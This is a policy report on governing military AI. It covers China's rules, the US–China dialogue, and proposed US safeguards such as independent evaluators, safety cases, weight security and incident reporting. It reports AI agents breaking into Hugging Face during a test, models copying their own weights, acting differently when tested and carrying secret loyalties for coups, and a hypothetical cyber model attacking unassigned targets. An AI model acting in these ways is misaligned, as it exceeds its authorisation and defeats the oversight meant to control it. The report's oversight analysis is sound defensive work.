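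Most analysts see no centralised race to AGI in China. The Wire China reported in September 2025 that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* judged in 2026 that Chinese companies are mostly competing on other things, with exceptions such as Liang and Wu. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* says China is not close to automating AI research, which American forecasts of a sudden lead depend on.

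The state's attitude could change if Chinese models become dangerous enough. In July 2026 ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* predicted that a Chinese company would soon match the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos, and a founder of the developer Z.ai expected this by the end of the year. Beijing would then have to decide whether to license such a model, lock it down or allow its release. If the government ended open releases and moved the leading researchers to guarded sites, the case for a national project would be much stronger. An American crash programme might also prompt these steps.

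### Safety rules and the military

Unlike the US federal government, China has binding rules for AI services offered to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities. Regulators softened an earlier draft of the measures under pressure from industry, according to War on the Rocks.

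A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how companies should test their models for these assessments. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The standard therefore separates justified refusals from mistaken ones, which the Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" failed to do. But many of the Chinese questions test for political content, such as challenges to the socialist system, and a model that passes may still be able to help with a cyberattack.

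The broader AI Safety Governance Framework, nonbinding guidance from September 2024, covers the misuse of AI to make weapons and the loss of human control, which a September 2025 revision covers in more detail. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments that are voluntary, like the White House accord, and include testing models for dangers before release.

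None of these measures restricts military use. The 2023 rules exempt organisations that do not offer their AI to the public, and the Cybersecurity Law leaves military networks to the Central Military Commission, the party and state body that commands the PLA. The commission may have its own strict rules, but outsiders cannot verify this. Once a military contractor has downloaded a company's model, the company's commitments also have little effect on how the contractor uses it.

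Chinese defence leaders have publicly committed to human control over weapons, and some PLA researchers openly worry about AI's reliability. Papers described in the Jamestown Foundation's study of DeepSeek warn that a smaller version of the model sometimes assigns targets too aggressively and that tests have used too few cases to support firm conclusions. Some of the researchers want human authority preserved and the claimed benefits verified to military standards, but their papers do not oblige commanders to wait for better tests.

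### The dialogue with the United States

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for handling serious AI incidents. The US government describes the dialogue as being about "super intelligence", a term it uses broadly. The White House announcement did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

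Trump also made clear that he did not intend to slow down. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", he told reporters (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). On 10 November, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more specific plans for cooperation, including exchanges on testing advanced models before release, preserving human control and reporting incidents directly. He did not say whether the incident channel was working (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

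The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people "should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions.

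In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more but is much vaguer. The meaning of a nuclear launch is clear, but the two governments might disagree about whether a drone strike is a "major military action". Being "involved" could mean choosing the target or merely approving a list that software has drawn up. Either military could probably accept this wording without changing how it works.

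Even a precise promise would be hard to verify, because an inspector cannot tell from a destroyed vehicle whether a person or a program chose it as a target. Tests of unreleased models are a more practical topic for discussion, although each side would be reluctant to reveal which capabilities worry it most.

The incident channel is the easiest part to judge, because either side would know whether the other had used it. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese company during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for a US government attack. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to find that its own agents were probably responsible, so a useful channel would require each side to warn the other before knowing the cause.

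## Ways to build safety into these partnerships

Governments can promise one another that people will control military AI, but each has to enforce the promise at home. In the United States, the most likely place for enforceable rules is the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The House passed its fiscal 2027 version, which includes a programme for reporting AI failures, on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own text in June, but a procedural vote failed on 14 July and the full Senate had not taken up the bill by mid-November.

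Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that a compromise text could appear within days. If Congress does not enact it by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and committees under Democratic chairs start again. Senator Jack Reed, who is in line to chair the Senate committee, and Senator Chris Coons wrote the bill on which most of its AI provisions are based. Coons and Reed (2026), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, accept that competition with China and Russia requires speed, but add that "speed must be matched with care". The fiscal 2027 provisions discussed below are still drafts, and some measures are only proposals from researchers or a company.

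### An evaluator independent of the user

An independent evaluator tests a model for the agency that wants to use it, but the evaluator answers to someone else. It needs staff with security clearances, a budget the agency cannot cut, and the power to block a model's use. The US Navy's submarine programme had a similar arrangement, in which the people who certified submarines were not responsible for meeting deadlines.

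By contrast, the defence act for fiscal 2026 puts the Defense Department's AI office in charge of the team that must write a standard framework for assessing AI models, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. The same office is responsible for getting models into use. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would also direct the office to aim for deployment within 30 days of a model's public release.

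The Senate committee chose a better candidate, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which would have to check that autonomous weapons and military AI work as expected against adversaries who adapt. The office does not buy weapons, but it answers to the defense secretary, who cut its staff in 2025. The Pentagon has also asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

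Congress could instead give the job to a body outside the department, such as the Commerce Department's CAISI, and fund it separately. Each contract would then require the company to show the evaluator the exact version it is delivering and its own test records. The contract would also bar the department from switching the model on until the evaluator has reported.

The department could fairly object that soldiers may suffer if an overly cautious civilian evaluator keeps a useful tool from them, while the evaluator faces no consequences. Congress could address this objection by letting the defense secretary overrule the evaluator in writing, with a copy to the armed services committees. The official responsible for the war would still make the decision, and there would be a record that the evaluator had warned him.

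Capture is harder to prevent because few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked for an AI company or hope to. A rule against joining a company within two years of testing its models would help, though it would leave even fewer evaluators. CNA reported that signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire their own auditors, which is a more basic weakness.

### Tests after every retraining

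Since a test result applies only to the version of the model tested, a retesting rule has to specify which changes require new tests and who can stop the model's use until those tests are done. New system instructions might need only a short automated check, but fine-tuning should require a full set of tests on the military version in classified conditions.

Testers need many runs to show that a model rarely does harm. If a model does nothing harmful in *n* independent runs, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, 300 clean runs rule out a rate above about 1 per cent, and 3,000 rule out a rate above about 0.1 per cent. These limits hold only if the test tasks resemble real ones and the model does not behave better when it detects a test.

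US law is moving much more slowly than the technology. The assessment framework is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

The House draft comes closest to creating a power to stop a model. After an incident serious enough for a department-wide response, the department would have to confirm that its fixes were in place "before continued operational use". But the official who judges an incident's severity would work for the secretary, and the rule would apply only after something had gone wrong. The draft would also extend the department's weapons policy to AI that merely recommends or influences decisions about force, and require "rapid revalidation"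 of such systems. The policy would then cover models that rank targets for an officer to approve, which the current directive on autonomous weapons probably does not cover.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wants rules that can change quickly. He told a Senate hearing in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. One of his examples was a space-based interceptor that might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of its launch. Such a short window is a good argument against requiring a person to approve each shot, but not against testing the interceptor beforehand.

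Retesting becomes a burden when an enemy changes tactics during a war and the military wants an updated model that week. The unit could keep using the last approved version while testers examine the new one, or the secretary could waive a test for a fixed period. Congress already requires notice within 30 days when the department waives its directive on autonomous weapons, and Basumallik and colleagues suggest a further notice whenever a waiver outlasts its expected end.

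### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. Operators now have to show why their platforms are safe, even if inspectors find no fault.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer can make that its AI model is safe. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a disaster, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted not to try, or it can rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have already earned trust. A military customer buys a cyber model because it can attack computers, so the developer cannot use the first argument. If the customer also asks for fewer refusals, the developer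 loses some of its evidence that the model can be trusted and has to rely more on outside controls, such as a network the model cannot leave.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for frontier training. Applying the requirement to training is the most useful part of the proposal, because a safety case due only at release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach. Large companies could afford to comply more easily than their smaller rivals, which is a reason to limit the rule to the largest training runs.

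Britain's experience also shows how a safety case can fail. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The contractor BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the safety case as paperwork.

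An AI company under deadline would be tempted to do the same. To make this less likely, the customer could pay a separate team to look for flaws in the argument, and the developer could state in advance which result would invalidate it, such as one attack on the wrong target in 3,000 runs. If that result occurred, a reviewer could withdraw approval without having to win a new debate about what it means.

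### Protecting the weights

All the other measures fail if someone steals the model's weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND define five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should usually defeat.

| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker working alone | Up to $10,000 |
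| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach the fifth level. A state can vet staff, inspect hardware for tampering, and warn a company that a particular group is targeting it. Its own hackers can also test the company's defences by attacking them much as a foreign intelligence service would.

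Companies can take some useful steps without state help, such as limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the servers can send out only one megabyte a second, copying the weights takes nearly 12 days, which gives security staff a fair chance to notice. The model's answers can still get through because they are text and need far less capacity.

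The fiscal 2026 defence act requires the department to develop security standards for AI contractors that cover insider threats, poisoned training data and tampering, and to write them into its procurement rules. The department must weigh the benefits of these standards against the drawback of "slowing down" AI development. A contract could set a minimum security level for each model and limit the number of copies, since each classified network with its own copy is another place the model could be stolen from.

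Strict security causes delay, excludes foreign researchers, and could help a company hide its safety failures. But it is mainly the weights and the details of attacks that need guarding, so the company can still tell an overseer with a security clearance how often its model misbehaved.

### Incident reports on secret work

U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, has the most detailed reporting rules. Suppliers of frontier models would have to report theft of weights, tampering or foreign spying within 72 hours of discovering it. A model's attempt to copy its own weights would count as theft. Suppliers would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour, such as deception or "unauthorized autonomous action". The defense secretary would then have another seven days to notify the armed services committees.

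The weakness is in who receives the reports. They would go first to Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also negotiates with the companies over their safeguards. The secretary would then pass them on to seven groups of officials, including the AI office, the National Security Agency and Cyber Command. The list does not include the department's inspector general or its operational testers, although the secretary could add them. Sending the first report to the inspector general as well would take almost no extra effort.

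The House programme is gentler and broader. It would collect reports of near misses as well as actual harm, give investigators access to logs, and emphasise "non-punitive reporting". Congress would get only an annual report on trends. The Senate text also includes a central record of AI incidents, so some version of this measure has the best chance of becoming law.

The law firm Wiley warned in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* that companies may hesitate to show the government unfinished models if they have to report every vulnerability. The House draft partly addresses this concern by forbidding the department to punish a company for a good-faith report. But the ban covers only punishment "on the basis of that report alone", so an official who wanted to drop a supplier could cite a second reason.

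Reports about secret systems could also leak, and some would describe attacks that work. Overseers rarely need to know how to carry out an attack, so the first notice could give the type of failure, the model and whether people are still using it, and leave the technical details in a classified annex.

### Congress, inspectors general and whistleblowers

Congress already receives annual reports on the autonomous weapons that the department approves. Gillibrand's bill would require the department to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deploys a new category of high-consequence AI, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. It would also require a joint resolution of Congress naming any autonomous weapon outside a short list of mostly defensive exceptions, and that permission would expire after three years.

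U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) would also involve the intelligence and judiciary committees. This would increase the number of people who could leak information, but the judiciary committees have much more experience than the armed services committees in protecting Americans from surveillance.

A committee that depends on the department for its information can easily miss things. Inspectors general, who audit departments from within and report to Congress, are supposed to catch what it misses. But the law lets the defense secretary block an audit of sensitive operations, as long as Congress learns of it. Inspectors general also depend on the president for their independence. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the department's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

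Whistleblowers are useful because they can report problems without being asked. Existing law protects defence contractors' employees who report lawbreaking, gross waste or a substantial danger to public safety, but a model's odd behaviour in a test may not fall into any of these categories. The House draft would protect people who report such behaviour, including employees of subcontractors at any tier. However, it seems to forbid retaliation only by the department, so an engineer dismissed by her own company would have to rely on existing law.

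The White House has made congressional oversight harder. Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information and to work with it on those requests, according to Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent*. He may want consistent answers and protection for secrets, but a company that needs government contracts will hesitate to tell a committee something the White House wants withheld. The companies also have influence through lobbying. AI-focused defence firms spent more than $10 million on it in the first nine months of 2026, according to the same report.

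Few members of Congress have the time or expertise to judge a model's test results, but Congress's auditors at the GAO could do it for them. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has called oversight of the Pentagon his party's top priority on the committee and plans to examine the Pentagon's contracts with private companies.

### Guards against a seizure of power

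Leaders who want to seize power illegally have always needed many people's help, and soldiers and officials can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this check by doing those people's work. They describe three dangers. A head of state could deploy military AI that is loyal only to him. Someone inside a company could train a model with a secret loyalty, which it would keep after the government bought it. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a coup.

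They recommend that military AI follow the law rather than one person's orders, that outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties, and that governments buy from several suppliers, as the Pentagon already does. Nobody yet has a reliable way to find a well-hidden loyalty in a finished model, so inspectors would also need records of how the company trained it and who could change the training data.

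Limits on domestic surveillance serve the same purpose, because a government that can track every opponent needs fewer soldiers. The Senate draft would forbid using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association judges the draft's protections less specific than those in the competing Democratic bills. Gillibrand's bill lists particular practices, such as giving Americans threat scores, mapping their associates or matching their identities across datasets. It would also stop the department from buying commercial data mainly to get around legal protections.

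A model that refuses unlawful orders is more controversial. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, but they can ask questions, and a court-martial can judge them afterwards. A model may misread the situation, or an enemy may trick it into treating a lawful order as a crime. The department would also see any trained refusal as giving the supplier a veto.

Congress could remove much of that last objection by writing a short list of forbidden acts itself, such as using force against Congress or the courts. Elected lawmakers would then set the limits, and every supplier would have to build in the same ones. The model could also pass a doubtful order to a second officer outside the first officer's chain of command, so that a mistake by the model would cause a delay rather than a lost battle.

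### Limits that another state could check

Rivals will not rely on American safeguards they cannot verify. The Senate draft forbids using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", and Gillibrand's bill would also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. Both are worthwhile, but a foreign government that can read the law still cannot inspect the command system to check whether the United States obeys it.

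Hardware is easier to check than software, because inspectors can count chips. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders have cleared for the final defence bill, is meant to show where exported American chips end up, according to Eastland. One way to locate a chip is to send it a coded challenge from a server in a known place and time the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

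The Chip Security Act is an export control, and Beijing is likely to see it as one. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over fears that its chips contained tracking functions. A treaty would require both countries to accept the same checks on their own soil. Checking a chip's location is also a weak limit by itself, because a chip in a known building could be training a weapon or a translation tool.

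Two states could still agree on things that inspectors can count, such as the number of advanced chips at a declared site, and require notice before training runs above a certain size. Critics would object that inspections help an adversary by revealing something about each side's capacity, but the help would be modest because satellites and electricity use already reveal much of it.

### One model from contract to shutdown

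Suppose a company supplies a cyber-capable model to a military unit on a classified network. The unit asks for fewer refusals, so the company fine-tunes a new version. In 500 simulated tasks, the new version attacks a computer outside its assigned target 10 times, whereas the old version did so once. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. At the new version's rate, a unit running 1,000 tasks a month could expect about 20 attacks a month that nobody ordered.

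| Stage | Who decides under present US rules | Who would decide under the measures above |
|---|---|---|
| Training and release | The company, which may offer the NSA up to 30 days of early access | The company, after a reviewer accepts its safety case |
| Contract | The department and the company; the department demands any lawful use | The same two, but law fixes the security level, the evaluator's access and the duty to report |
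| Fewer refusals | The unit and the company, with no general duty to tell anyone else | The same two, but the change reopens the safety case |
| Testing the new version | The department or the company, if either chooses to test | The independent evaluator, before the unit may use it |
| Response to the attacks | The department; the company can object or decline to supply the version | The evaluator blocks the version; the secretary can overrule in writing |
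| Telling Congress | The department, mostly at its discretion | The company reports within 7 days, and the secretary notifies the committees within 7 more |

Current rules leave several gaps for this model. The department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber tools. The assessments due by January 2028 would not cover a version with only 200 users. A company that withheld the new version for safety reasons could be designated a supply-chain risk, as Anthropic was, which would give its engineers a reason to look less hard for problems.

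Gillibrand's bill would close part of the gap. It requires written approval from an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before the military uses AI in cyber operations that are "reasonably likely to create effects outside" the department's own systems. A tool meant only to defend the unit's network would not normally need this approval, but a test in which it attacked outside computers 10 times in 500 would be good evidence that it should.

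With all the measures in place, the unit would go back to the old version on the day of the result. That version is also imperfect, with one attack in 500 runs, so the evaluator might restrict it to tasks that a person supervises. The company could then repair the new version by retraining it to recognise the limits of its assignment, or the network's managers could give it passwords and connections only for the assigned target. Restricting its access is usually quicker and does not depend on the model's good behaviour, though a skilled model might find a way around it.

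The evaluator would then want about 3,000 clean runs to show a rate below 0.1 per cent. If each took an hour and 100 ran at once, they would finish in 30 hours. Most of the delay would come from people reading the logs and arguing about them, perhaps for a week or two. If the unit could not wait, the secretary could approve the new version for 30 days and tell Congress why.

These steps would require a particular person to make and record the decision at each stage. Today, the new version could go into service without anyone outside the unit and the company knowing that the model had changed. Even with these steps, the model could still be unsafe in some respects, because the evaluator might have tested the wrong tasks or the secretary might overrule the evaluator every time.

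### What the measures cost

Critics of such measures mostly warn of delay, leaks, vetoes by suppliers and evaluators who lose their independence. The burden falls unevenly.

| Measure | Delay | Leaks | Supplier veto | Capture of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator | Days or weeks per model | More cleared people see the model | None, since the evaluator decides | High, because experts move between companies and evaluators |
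| Tests after retraining | Recurs with each update; the old version stays in use | Test tasks may reveal real targets | Small | Moderate, as testers face pressure to pass updates quickly |
| Safety cases | Long for the first case, shorter for changes | The case lists the system's weak points | Some, since the company writes the argument | High if reviewers cannot challenge the company's experts |
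| Weight security | Slows research and hiring | Reduces them | Depends on who holds the weights | Low |
| Incident reports | Very little | Reports may describe working attacks | None | High if reports go only to the buyer |
| Congress, inspectors general, whistleblowers | Up to 15 days before a new category of use | More readers of secret material | None | Moderate, through lobbying and White House pressure |
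| Guards against coups | Mistaken refusals could hold up lawful orders | Inspectors see training records | High, unless Congress writes the limits | Moderate, since someone must interpret "lawful" |
| Limits another state can check | Inspections and notice periods | Highest, because a rival sees the sites | None | Inspectors depend on the host's cooperation |
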